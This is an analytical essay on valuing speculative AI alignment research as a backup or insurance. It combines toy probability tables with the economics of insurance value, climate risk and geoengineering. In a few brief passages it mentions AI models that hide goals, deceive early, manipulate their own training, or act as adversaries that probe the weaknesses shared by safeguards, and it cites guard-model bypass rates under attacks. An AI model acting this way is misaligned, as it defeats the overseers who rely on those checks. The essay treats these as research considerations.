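An example with three kinds of world shows how much shared difficulty can matter. Suppose alignment is easy with probability 0.5, medium with probability 0.3 and hard with probability 0.2. Agenda A is unlikely to succeed but works best when alignment is easy, while agenda B works best when alignment is hard. Assume that within each kind of world, the agendas succeed or fail independently of mainstream methods. An agenda's backup value in each world is then its chance of success times the chance that mainstream methods fail.

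| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this world | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Mainstream methods succeed | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.629 |
| Agenda A succeeds | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.067 |
| Agenda B succeeds | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.036 |
| Backup value of A | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| Backup value of B | 0 | 0.020 | 0.118 | 0.030 |

The last column is the average across the three worlds, weighted by their probabilities. For B it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.020 + 0.2 × 0.118 = 0.030.

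A succeeds almost twice as often as B, but B adds about two and a half times as much to the overall chance of success. Most of A's successes come in easy worlds, where mainstream methods nearly always work anyway. A's success is independent of mainstream success within each kind of world, but across all worlds their covariance is +0.013. B's covariance with mainstream success is −0.016. If each agenda kept its overall chance of success but was independent of mainstream methods overall, A would be the better choice, with a backup value of 0.025 compared with 0.013 for B.

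If easy worlds keep their probability of 0.5, B adds more than A as long as hard worlds have a probability above about 4 percent. B's 12 percent chance of success in hard worlds is more questionable. If it were below 3 percent, A would add more.

An agenda that did better as alignment got harder for everyone would be surprising, so "hard" has to mean hard for mainstream methods in particular, for reasons that don't affect the agenda or even help it. Early deception might be such a reason for Scientist AI. An agenda's supporters should be able to name one, because otherwise its chances of success probably fall as alignment gets harder, as A's do.

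### Too little time or money

Two methods with nothing technical in common can still fail together if both need time. Suppose there is an even chance that developers have plenty of it, in which case mainstream methods have a 0.9 chance of success and a speculative agenda 0.09. If time is short, the chances fall to 0.5 and 0.01. On average they are still 0.7 and 0.05, the figures for which an independent agenda had a backup value of 0.015. But now, even with independence in each case, the backup value is

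0.5 × 0.1 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.007,

less than half as much. Short timelines probably hurt speculative research more than mainstream research, since it starts further from a usable method.

Developers' unwillingness to pay for safety is harder to classify. In Dung and Mai's table it threatens Scientist AI but not RLHF, which suggests that the two would fail in different circumstances. But a developer in a hurry can also use a cheap method badly, by skipping tests or ignoring warnings. If mainstream methods failed for that reason, the same developer would be unlikely to adopt a slower and more expensive one. Even an agenda that succeeds as research can arrive too late or go unused. After a visible failure that people survived, though, developers and governments might pay for a method they had previously rejected. So cost raises the correlation between the methods' failures most when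 failures are hidden or sudden.

### When AI does the research

Automated research could become another common cause of failure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute imagine AI agents writing ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't pursuing a hidden goal. The risk looks low if the papers are treated as independent, but the true risk is much higher if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave.

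Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such shared errors. The agents may have the same weights and training data, the human reviewers may have the same biases, and the research may use the same concepts and methods. An agenda with unusual premises avoids only some of the shared concepts and methods. If the same agents and reviewers work on it, a mistake that the agents tend to make and the reviewers tend to miss could ruin both the mainstream research and its backup. Training agents on human approval makes this worse, because the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers overlook. Correlations can also change abruptly. For example, if a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

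Using another company's model for the backup may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at about 0.77 on average. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among models that are more accurate or come from the same developer. Forecasting and answering test questions are very different from developing a theory of agency, and newer models may behave differently. Still, if the pattern holds, better research agents could make fewer but more correlated mistakes.

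Automation will probably also help some kinds of research sooner than others. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents look for training methods that would reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery, and the agents succeeded on all ten. Experienced human researchers also suggested methods for seven of the problems. On those seven, the best automated method beat the best human one, although the humans had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

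All ten problems had benchmarks, and the experiments didn't cover tasks such as scalable oversight, where success is hard to score. A later version of the paper has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). If automation mainly helps with measurable problems, it should make mainstream methods more reliable where alignment is easy or of medium difficulty. In the three-world example, raising mainstream success in medium worlds from 0.5 to 0.8 would reduce A's backup value by 38 percent but B's by only 12 percent.

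The agents could read and extend one another's methods. As they worked, their scores rose, but their ideas became no more original and slightly less varied. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 42 to 66 on one problem and from 39 to 64 on another. People who want automated research to produce a backup may need to require variety in a similar way, at least where they have no benchmark for identifying the best idea.

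### Objections to aiming at hard worlds

Wentworth advised researchers to work on the worlds where trial and error fails. A commenter on his essay called the division into worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it fails a false dichotomy. If difficulty comes in degrees, research on RLHF might still fix enough problems for humanity to survive, provided that the threshold for survival isn't too high.

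Wentworth replied that alignment researchers aren't needed where trial and error works, because customers complain, engineers report bugs, and companies train the problems away. The commenter answered that this leaves out the worlds in between. In those worlds, RLHF might work only because people had studied it in advance, or it might fail but lead them to a better method because they had found its faults early.

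Wentworth accepted that the argument depends on worlds in between being rare enough to ignore. In the three-world example, the disagreement is about the probability of medium worlds. Suppose more mainstream research raised the chance of success in medium worlds from 0.5 to 0.6. If medium worlds have a probability of 0.3, this would add 0.03 to the overall chance of success, as much as agenda B. If their probability were only 0.02, it would add 0.002. Wentworth thinks that relying on trial and error will almost certainly fail, which is a more extreme view than the argument requires.

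Wentworth also replied more generally that doing slightly more of what everyone already does is rarely the best way to help, because the problems that remain tend to be those the usual approach handles badly. This is plausible for the parts of RLHF that companies would pay for anyway, but less persuasive for research that looks for hidden faults in RLHF, because that research brings a company little immediate profit.

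Another commenter asked whether anyone can make progress in worlds where trial and error fails. Technical fields usually advance by trial and error, so research without it is unlikely to succeed. The commenter also suggested that researchers can sometimes restate a hard problem so that they can test solutions on simple cases. Wentworth agreed that making hidden problems visible enough to iterate on is one of the main approaches, and called this the central reason to value interpretability.

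That is a significant concession, because interpretability is a mainstream method. Someone can accept Wentworth's advice to aim at hard worlds and still do mainstream research. The objection also bears on B's 12 percent chance of success in hard worlds, which is the least certain number in the example.

*Senses of Alignment By Default* argues, like Wentworth, that extra effort changes little if alignment happens by default, and adds that it also achieves little if alignment is intractable. Effort therefore matters most in worlds where the problem is hard but solvable. The essay calls these "affectable worlds" and says they should get most of the attention, even though it puts their probability slightly below 50 percent. LessWrong automatically rejected the essay under its rule against AI-written text, but the argument can still be judged on its merits.

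Agenda A fits this description. Its backup value peaks in the medium world at 0.025, compared with 0.005 in the easy world and 0.010 in the hard one. But Agenda B's backup value peaks in hard worlds, at 0.118, because a problem that defeats mainstream methods can still be solvable by other means. The argument is a good reason to avoid worlds that are too hard for the agenda in question, whether or not they are too hard for RLHF.

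### If the AI is an adversary

Worlds may also differ in what makes alignment difficult. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* (Lau and Irving, 2026) describes two extreme possibilities, based on a talk by Irving.

In the first scenario, Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant, so one weak point can be fatal. In the second, Basinland, alignment is hard but nothing is working against the developers. If they get a system close enough to good behavior, further training can correct the remaining flaws, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one.

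A second method is most likely to make up for the first one's faults in Basinland, but mainstream methods also have their best chance there. In Adversaria, the system can look for weaknesses that all the methods share. How well a safeguard works may also depend on the opponent. In experiments by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard model let through 3 percent of harmful requests under one form of attack and 19 percent under another that used far less computation. Adding another layer of the same kind may therefore help little in Adversaria. An agenda like Scientist AI aims instead to build a system that has no reason to become an adversary, which is probably the best reason to think it could work where mainstream methods don't.

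Nobody knows which description is more accurate, and the answer may depend on how developers train and use their systems. Lau and Irving recommend techniques that would be useful either way, such as interpretability. That is reasonable advice for choosing a single method, but it doesn't identify the best backup, because a method that works in Basinland adds little if mainstream methods would also work there.

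They also recommend tests that would show which world we are in. With a clear answer, developers could know when to switch methods, which would make every backup more useful. Lau and Irving concede that all of the Alignment Project's bets might fail. Even then, evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard could persuade governments and companies to delay deployment. The backup value of the individual agendas doesn't include this benefit.

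## What concave evaluation adds

A funder who gives bad outcomes extra weight needs a rule for how much extra. The usual rule in economics is to maximize expected utility with a concave utility function, under which each further unit of good counts for less than the one before. A gain then counts for more in a bad state than in a good one. (Risk functions, which adjust the weight of probabilities, are an alternative.)

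### Where the insurance value comes from

Let B be the background outcome, X the gain from a piece of research and u the utility function. Marginal utility, u′(B), is the extra utility from one more unit of good when the outcome is B. If u is concave, u′(B) falls as B rises.

Without the research, expected utility is E[u(B)], where E means the expected value. With the research, it is E[u(B + X)]. For a small gain, u(B + X) is approximately u(B) + u′(B)X, so the research adds about E[u′(B)X]. By the definition of covariance,

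E[u′(B)X] = E[u′(B)]E[X] + Cov(u′(B), X).

The first term on the right is the average marginal utility times the expected gain, which is what the research would add if it delivered the same gain in every state. The second term is positive when the gains tend to be larger in states where an extra unit adds more utility.

Utility has no natural unit, so it helps to divide everything by the average marginal utility:

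value of the research = E[X] + Cov(u′(B), X) / E[u′(B)].

The last part is the insurance value. It has the same units as the outcome, and the whole sum is the guaranteed gain that would be as good as the research.

The family is choosing between a wood stove and an efficient heater, each with an expected value of $200. Suppose a dollar adds 1 unit of utility in an ordinary winter and 1.5 during a power cut, for an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1. The stove adds 0.2 × 1.5 × 1,000 = 300 units of utility, which is worth as much as a certain 300/1.1 = $273. The heater adds 0.8 × 1 × 250 = 200 units, worth $182. Subtracting the $200 expected value gives the stove an insurance value of $73 and the heater one of −$18.

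In *The Insurance Value of Medical Innovation*, Lakdawalla, Malani and Reif similarly split the value of a new treatment into a conventional value and an insurance value. The insurance value is zero for someone indifferent to risk, because marginal utility is then the same in every state. They also point out that it becomes negative if an extra dollar does less for people when they are sick than when they are well. This can't happen in the formula above, because B and X both measure how good things are and u is concave. It could happen for a funder who measured gains in money or computing power, which may be of little use after a catastrophe.

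### When the only outcomes are catastrophe and success

The formula assumes a small gain, but alignment research could turn a catastrophe into a success, which is a huge gain with a small probability. For a gain that large, the formula must use the average slope of u between the outcomes with and without the research instead of the marginal utility.

Suppose catastrophe and success are the only possible outcomes, and P is the probability of success. Expected utility is then

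u(catastrophe) + P × [u(success) − u(catastrophe)].

A project that raises P by some amount adds that amount times the bracket. The bracket is the same for every project, so a funder should rank projects by how much they raise the probability of success. The curvature of u changes the size of the bracket but not the ranking.

The insurance argument has a serious problem, because concave evaluation doesn't favor a speculative agenda that serves as a backup over research that makes the main methods less likely to fail. In the earlier example, mainstream methods had a 0.7 chance of success and an independent speculative agenda raised the overall chance to 0.715. A concave evaluator would value mainstream research that raised the chance from 0.7 to 0.715 exactly as much, since it too would make a difference only in cases that would otherwise have ended in catastrophe.

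Concave utility does lower the value of projects that make a success better. The previous comparison included a project that made the good outcome 2.14 percent better and had the same expected value as the agenda, 0.015. If catastrophe is worth 0 and success 1, then with square-root utility the agenda still adds 0.015, but the improvement adds only 0.7 × (√1.0214 − 1) = 0.0075. The agenda is therefore worth twice as much as the improvement, and so is any mainstream research that raises the chance of success by the same 0.015.

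### Three outcomes

Not every survivable future would be equally good. Suppose things go catastrophically with probability 0.2 (worth 0), turn out mediocre with probability 0.3 (worth 60) and go well with probability 0.5 (worth 100). Three projects each add 0.6 to the expected value:

| Project | What it changes | Chance that it makes the difference | Gain in expected value | Gain in expected square-root utility |
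|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Catastrophe becomes mediocre | 0.2 × 5% = 0.010 | 0.6 | 0.077 |
| M | Mediocre becomes good | 0.3 × 5% = 0.015 | 0.6 | 0.034 |
| N | Catastrophe becomes good | 0.2 × 3% = 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.060 |

The last column gives each chance multiplied by the difference in square roots. For L that is 0.010 × (√60 − 0) = 0.077, and for M it is 0.015 × (√100 − √60) = 0.034. A square-root evaluator therefore values L about 2.3 times as highly as M, whereas a risk-neutral one would be indifferent.

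N has a smaller chance of success than L but a better result if it works, and many speculative agendas look more like N than L. Under concave evaluation, N ranks above M but below L, because the step from 60 to 100 counts for less than the steps before it. So a funder who accepts the insurance argument has a reason to prefer research that is more likely to prevent the worst outcome over research with a smaller chance of solving the whole problem.

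M also shows that a negative covariance with the background outcome B isn't enough to make research a hedge, because insurance value depends on how its gains covary with marginal utility, u′(B). M's gains arrive when the outcome is somewhat worse than the average of 68, so their covariance with B is −4.8, compared with −40.8 for L. But M does nothing in the catastrophe, where marginal utility is highest, so its gains tend to come where an extra unit counts for less than average.

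Whether to take the square root also depends on what the numbers 0, 60 and 100 measure. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by the research organization Forethought, gives a future the value *p* if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. On that scale, a mediocre future valued at 60 out of 100 is as good as a 60 percent chance of the best one. The number already includes the evaluator's attitude to risk, so taking its square root would count that attitude twice, and L and M are equally good. The square root makes sense only if the numbers measure something else, such as total well-being. The square-root evaluator then thinks the mediocre future is as good as a 77 percent chance of the best one.

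### How bad the catastrophe is

L's advantage over M depends on the value of the catastrophe and on the shape of the utility function. This table gives the value of L divided by the value of M, with the other two outcomes still worth 60 and 100:

| Value of catastrophe | Linear utility | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
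| 1 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 11 |
| 0.000001 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 23 |

With square-root utility, it hardly matters whether the catastrophe is worth 0.01 or nothing, but with logarithmic utility, every tenfold reduction in that value adds 3 to the ratio, which grows without limit as the value approaches zero. A funder who used logarithmic utility would have to decide whether a catastrophe preserves a hundredth of a unit of value or a millionth, and choosing a millionth would double L's advantage. I can't see how anyone could justify that level of precision.

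### The dismal theorem

Economists have argued over a similar problem since Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He asks how much consumption people should give up today for one extra sure unit in a future that climate change makes uncertain. Apart from discounting, the answer is the average marginal utility in that future, E[u′(B)], divided by marginal utility today.

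People have to use limited data, with few or no disasters, to estimate how widely future outcomes are spread. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data gives the distribution a fat tail, so the probability of an extreme outcome falls slowly as the outcome gets worse. Marginal utility rises faster than that probability falls, so average marginal utility is infinite unless something limits how bad outcomes can get.

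Weitzman sets a floor on consumption by asking how much society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. If civilization is worth 100 times annual consumption per person, his formula gives a floor of about 1 percent of today's consumption. If it is worth 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1 percent. Under the utility function he uses for these figures, a unit of consumption at the 1 percent floor counts for about 10,000 times as much as one today, and a unit at the 0.1 percent floor counts for about a million times as much.

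An infinite average marginal utility doesn't make any project infinitely valuable. Square-root utility has infinite marginal utility at zero, yet moving the world from 0 to 60 adds only 7.7 units of utility. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, show that where Weitzman's measure applies, society should still spend only a finite amount on protection. They add that, in general, the analysis must consider marginal utility together with the investment's returns in each state, which is the purpose of the covariance term.

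Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds this reply unconvincing for climate change because it assumes that people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. Alignment research can't guarantee such a transfer either. An agenda with a 5 percent chance of success would leave most of the catastrophes in place. Millner also notes that if utility is logarithmic or more sharply curved, any chance of zero consumption makes welfare diverge. A project that cut that chance from 20 percent to 19 would leave expected utility at minus infinity, so comparing expected utilities couldn't show that the project helped.

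Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroid impacts, they wouldn't affect which policy was best, however terrible they were. Likewise, putting extra weight on the worst states doesn't make a speculative agenda more valuable if it wouldn't work in those states.

Nordhaus also thinks the utility function is unrealistic. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it would hit. Millner considers this kind of objection the strongest. He recommends utility functions that stay finite at zero, and shows that for a reasonable range of parameter values, the answer then depends fairly little on the most extreme outcomes. But he warns that social welfare can still diverge, even when every individual's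 utility is bounded, if a few people are extremely averse to risk.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls infinity a "side show" and is more concerned that the results depend on arbitrary choices about extremes. He compares two distributions for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4 percent under the fat-tailed distribution and less than one in a million under the other. He counts "runaway rogue computers" among other possible global catastrophes, and suggests that last-resort options such as geoengineering might deserve a niche role in climate policy.

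His worry applies much more to the logarithmic column of the table than to the square-root column. Extinction also gives no particular reason to use a function that falls to minus infinity. As Millner points out, it makes no sense to imagine consumption falling to zero while the population stays the same. If the value of the future is the total well-being of the people in it, a future without people is worth zero, which is worse than the alternatives but finite. If the function has a finite floor, L is worth perhaps two or three times as much as M, which is enough to decide a close comparison but not to justify an agenda with a negligible chance of success.

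### Whether the value of the future is concave

Money has diminishing returns because people spend it on the most urgent things first. It isn't obvious that flourishing lives also have diminishing returns, since the billionth person's life is as good for that person as the first person's was. On total views, the value of the future is the sum of the well-being in it, so twice as many equally good lives are twice as good. If 0, 60 and 100 measure total well-being, a risk-neutral person who holds such a view is indifferent between L and M, and the insurance value is zero.

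Forethought calls a view linear if the value people could achieve grows in proportion to the resources they control. Such a view would probably not put a mediocre future at 60. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of what was possible. One of Forethought's examples uses a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. On that scale, a very good civilization confined to our solar system, which Forethought calls common-sense utopia, is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on a bounded one.

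The comparison changes drastically if common-sense utopia replaces the mediocre outcome and the probabilities stay the same. L is then worth about 2.7 times as much as M on the bounded view, but M is worth about 15,000 times as much as L on the linear view, because surviving in one solar system is barely better than extinction and nearly all the value lies in expanding beyond it.

A linear view rates a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people find that hard to accept, and it is one of the main reasons to think that value has an upper bound. Returns diminish as value approaches that bound. A more technical reason comes from a 1934 result by the mathematician Karl Menger, cited by Millner. Menger showed that every unbounded utility function gives rise to some version of the St. Petersburg paradox, in which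 a gamble with only finite prizes has infinite expected utility. Forethought acknowledges that someone can hold a linear view of value and still refuse extreme gambles on other grounds.

Forethought's main objection to bounded views is that most of them are nearly linear in practice. If the bound applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe contains a vast number of other civilizations, then humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. In the three-outcome example, adding 100 units of value elsewhere makes the outcomes 100, 160 and 200, and under square-root utility L is then worth only 1.18 times as much as M. With 10,000 units elsewhere, the ratio is 1.002.

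This argument works only if there is a lot of value elsewhere. If the rest of the universe is empty, a bound on the value of everything is a bound on the value of humanity's future, and L keeps its advantage. Forethought thinks other civilizations very likely exist, most of them too far away to observe.

A funder could apply the bound only to the difference that humanity makes. Forethought replies that such a view can prefer one option even when another is at least as likely to bring the universe up to every level of value, and more likely to reach some. The view also has to combine good and bad things. If it bounds them separately, a civilization spread over 10²² stars can lose half its achievable value because one star's worth of resources goes to something bad. If it subtracts the bad from the good first, a future in which millions of good galaxies cancel out millions of bad ones can go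 from worthless to mostly great when someone adds a single good solar system. These are real problems, although a funder who cares mainly about whether people survive and live well may find them easier to accept than the linear view's gambles.

Someone unsure which view is right could average them, but the average depends on how the views are put on a common scale. Forethought gives equal credence to one linear view and two bounded ones. If the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views, common-sense utopia has an average value of 0.53. In the modified example, M is then worth about 1.3 times as much as L, so a one-third credence in the linear view is enough to reverse the bounded views' ranking.

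Forethought doubts that this scale is right. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On this scale, someone who learned that would have had to cut the linear view's weight in decisions about familiar things to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. The scales Forethought finds more plausible give the linear view more influence, which would favor M further. One reply is that unbounded views should have most of their influence in worlds where far more value is possible, and so little in this one.

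Disagreement about concavity therefore matters a great deal when a funder compares preventing a catastrophe with improving a future that people would survive anyway, but not when the funder compares two agendas that would turn the same catastrophe into the same success. On any view where the success is better than the catastrophe, the better agenda is the one that raises the probability of success more, and the same is true for any weighted average of such views.

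## What medical research and climate policy show

The formulas alone don't show how large insurance value is in practice, or whether a given investment has any. Economists have tried to measure it in medicine and climate policy. New medical treatments appear to have a good deal of it. Many economists expected emissions cuts to work as insurance, but some now think the cuts do the reverse.

### Medical treatments as insurance

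Health economists usually value a treatment by multiplying what a sick person would pay for it by the chance of falling ill. Lakdawalla and colleagues call this the conventional value. The insurance value is the extra amount people would pay before they know whether they will fall ill.

Their example uses hypothetical numbers for Parkinson's disease. A year in perfect health is worth $50,000, and Parkinson's lowers quality of life from 80 percent of perfect health to 40 percent, a loss of $20,000 a year. A new treatment costs $5,000 a year and raises quality of life to 70 percent. Patients gain $15,000 and pay $5,000, so the conventional calculation gives a net value of $10,000 a year. But the treatment also helps people who don't have the disease, because they now risk losing only $10,000 a year instead of $20,000. Half of that remaining loss is in health and half is in medical bills, which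 health insurance can cover.

Any treatment that is worth its price to a sick person reduces total risk in this way, as long as an extra dollar does more for people when they are sick than when they are well. Economists disagree about whether illness in itself makes money more useful. Someone who is ill may need to pay for help at home, but may also be unable to enjoy a vacation. Lakdawalla and colleagues need to assume only that people want to insure their income against illness, which is easier to accept because illness usually lowers earnings or adds expenses.

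They assumed in their estimates that income falls by 20 percent during illness and that relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises, is 2. An extra dollar is then worth 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as much to a sick person as to a healthy one. In a simple case with one sick state and one healthy state, a small improvement in treatment would be worth at most 56 percent more than its conventional value. Large improvements for very sick people can exceed their conventional value by much more.

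Lakdawalla and colleagues took the distribution of health from a national survey with almost 80,000 observations, and valued an improvement that went entirely to people in the two worst of nine equally likely states of health. Insurance value added 14 percent to the conventional value for men aged 18 to 34, but 225 percent for women aged 80 and over, who face a much wider range of health. Over a lifetime it added 38 percent for men and 62 percent for women, which they summarize as about 50 percent. The figure would have been lower if the same gains had gone to healthier people. It also depends on risk aversion, for which published estimates run from less than 1 to more than 10.

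Lakdawalla and colleagues reported larger numbers in an earlier version, a 2015 working paper. They calculated that conventional methods underestimated historical health gains by 30 to 80 percent, and that insurance value added 100 percent on average across a large set of treatments. In the published version, they leave out the comparison of treatments and call the remaining calculation a "stylized numerical exercise". The 50 percent figure is best read as evidence that insurance value can be substantial.

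Lakdawalla and colleagues say that their framework could apply to any innovation that is very valuable in a bad state. That would include an alignment method that worked after others had failed. But they estimate the value of treatments that already exist, and a speculative agenda will probably never produce a method. Philipson and Zanjani, whom they cite, treat spending on medical research as an insurance premium that pays out only if the research leads to a treatment. For small gains, the chance of failure lowers the conventional value and the insurance value in the same proportion, if the research is as likely to succeed in bad states as in good ones. So if insurance value adds 50 percent to the value of a treatment, it also adds 50 percent to the value of a one-in-twenty chance of that treatment, not counting the cost of the research.

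Insurance value is a reason to favor a Parkinson's drug over a cream for mild eczema. As with alignment methods, it is not a reason to favor an unusual Parkinson's drug over an improvement to the standard one if both would help equally sick patients by the same amount.

### Whether cutting emissions is insurance

The argument that climate policy is insurance starts from uncertainty about how harmful warming will be. If it turns out to be unusually harmful, people will be poorer, and every ton of carbon dioxide they avoided emitting will have prevented more damage, so emissions cuts help most when people are worst off. In the model in *Declining CO2 Price Paths* (2019), the right price for carbon dioxide rises with society's aversion to risk, as it should if emissions cuts are insurance. Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, likewise find that the risk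 of high damages in the long term justifies stringent cuts soon.

Bauer and colleagues assume that, apart from climate damage and the cost of climate policy, consumption grows at a fixed rate, so their model leaves out futures made poor or rich by unusually slow or fast productivity growth. In *The climate beta*, Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2017) argue that earlier studies found climate policy to be insurance because they made the same assumption. They treat growth as uncertain instead. When productivity grows quickly, people become richer, but they also produce and emit more, so the planet warms further. An additional ton of emissions then does more damage, partly because damage rises faster than temperature and partly because there is more output to lose. Through this effect, cutting emissions brings the largest benefits when people are already rich.

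Dietz and colleagues measure the balance with a number from finance called beta. A beta of 1 means the benefits of cutting emissions are 1 percent higher in futures where consumption is 1 percent higher. Insurance has a negative beta. If climate change costs about 5 percent of output and damage rises with the square of temperature, a simple version of their model gives a beta of about 2.2 when growth is the only uncertainty. Beta is about −19 when the only uncertainty is how strongly the climate responds to emissions, or how harmful warming is.

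The second number has less influence than its size suggests, because it describes a source of risk that changes consumption by only a few percent, whereas uncertainty about a century of growth can change it far more. When both kinds of uncertainty are present, beta is roughly an average of the two numbers, weighted by how much of the variation in consumption each kind causes. On these figures, cutting emissions would be insurance only if climate uncertainty caused more than about a tenth of the variation.

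To estimate the balance more realistically, Dietz and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. They varied ten uncertain quantities and allowed for very high climate sensitivity and catastrophic damage. For the rest of this century, beta was between 0.9 and 1. Productivity shocks alone produced a beta slightly above 1, and climate sensitivity was the only other uncertainty that changed beta much by itself. They conclude that cutting emissions has no insurance value and adds to the risk that future generations bear.

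A high beta also means that the benefits of cutting emissions grow with the economy, and for plausible numbers this raises the expected benefit by more than the added risk subtracts. Prest (2023), in *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta*, argues that analysts often account for the risk but not the larger expected benefit. They estimate damages in a single typical future and then discount them at a rate that includes a penalty for risk. If beta is positive, they underestimate the cost of carbon, because they leave out the very rich futures in which damages are largest.

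Economists still disagree about whether beta is positive or negative. According to Prest, the 2023 version of DICE assumes a beta of 0.6, while others argue for a negative one. Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence exists on how damages scale with income. If a given amount of warming cost rich and poor societies the same absolute amount, the beta due to growth would be about 1 lower, and cutting emissions would be much closer to insurance.

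### Solar geoengineering as a hedge

Speculative alignment research has a closer counterpart in solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, for example with particles in the stratosphere. Moreno-Cruz and Keith (2012), in *Climate policy under uncertainty*, model a planner who first decides how far to cut emissions, then learns how sensitive the climate is, and then decides how much geoengineering to use. In their model, there is a 10 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 8.5°C instead of 2.6°C. The planner finds out too late to undo past emissions but can still use geoengineering.

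If geoengineering had no side effects, having it available would reduce the expected cost of climate change by about 85 percent. Even if using it to cancel all the warming did as much damage as the warming itself, the option would still reduce the expected cost by about 50 percent, because a planner could wait and use a lot of it only if the climate turned out to be very sensitive.

Moreno-Cruz and Keith call this insurance, but the planner in their model minimizes expected cost and is indifferent to risk. The savings therefore correspond to an alignment agenda's backup value, not its insurance value.

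They attribute the savings mainly to speed, because geoengineering works soon after someone decides to use it. A speculative alignment agenda, by contrast, may need many years of research before it works. In *Climate Tipping Points and Solar Geoengineering*, Heutel, Moreno Cruz and Shayegh (2015) distinguish between using geoengineering as insurance against an irreversible tipping point and as a remedy after one. If people permanently lost control of AI, they could not apply a remedy afterward.

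A backup can also be worth having even if it works badly in the case it is meant for. Ricke, Rowlands and colleagues (2012), in *Effectiveness of Stratospheric Solar-Radiation Management as a Function of Climate Sensitivity*, simulated geoengineering in 43 variants of a climate model. Geoengineering was worst at restoring regional climates to their earlier state in the variants where the climate was most sensitive, which is when people would be most likely to want it. But compared with doing nothing, it helped most in those variants, cutting the rate of regional temperature change by more than 90 percent on average and the rate of precipitation change by more than half.

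A backup's value depends on how much better it is than doing nothing. An agenda that would leave people in a fairly poor position after mainstream methods failed could still be very valuable, because the alternative is a catastrophe.

Critics worry that the prospect of geoengineering will lead governments to cut emissions less. Harding, Belaia and Keith (2022), in *The value of information about solar geoengineering*, represent this as overconfidence. In their model, a planner who believes that geoengineering works perfectly, when it can prevent only about 40 percent of climate damage, loses about $115 trillion. The opposite mistake costs about $95 trillion. If the planner instead learns the truth in 2050, overconfidence costs at most $1.9 trillion, while banning geoengineering until then costs about $10 trillion.

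Overconfidence appears to do little harm in the second calculation partly because the planner is sure to discover the mistake and can still change course. Developers who relied too much on an alignment backup might discover their mistake only when the backup failed. Harding and colleagues also assume a single planner who acts for the whole world. They concede that real governments might cooperate less once they knew that geoengineering worked, or that one government might use it alone and start a conflict.

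They also estimate that reducing uncertainty about geoengineering's effectiveness by a third by 2030 would be worth about $4.5 trillion, while a research program might cost around $2 billion. The estimate leaves out the chance that the program would fail to reduce the uncertainty. Even with a 99 percent chance of failure, the program would be worth $45 billion on average, so the omission hardly matters here. But it would matter far more for a speculative alignment agenda, whose chance of success is one of the main things funders disagree about.

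### What doesn't transfer to alignment

Medical economists can use surveys and medical records to measure how often people fall ill, how much health they lose and how far their income drops. Dietz and colleagues had British and American productivity data going back to 1820. But nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often mainstream methods will fail on much stronger systems, or how much people would lose if they did.

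Economists can also look at what investors pay to avoid risk, but even with market data their estimates vary widely. For a project with a beta of 1, Dietz and colleagues report that the returns on American investments imply a discount rate about 5 percentage points above the risk-free rate. A standard formula, applied to the volatility of consumption in their own simulations with a risk aversion of 2, implies only 0.2 points. They favor the larger, market-based number because three decades of research suggest that the formula misses important features of real risk, but funders of alignment research have no market from which to estimate one.

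The share prices of AI companies are a poor substitute, since investors care about futures in which they can still collect their returns. Shares can also be unexpected hedges. In the model in *Climate Risk Pricing* (Gârleanu and Pedersen, 2025), polluting companies do well in bad futures where low carbon taxes let climate damage worsen, so investors who worry about the climate should hold those companies' shares. The better hedge can be either polluting or clean companies, depending on the mix of policy and climate shocks.

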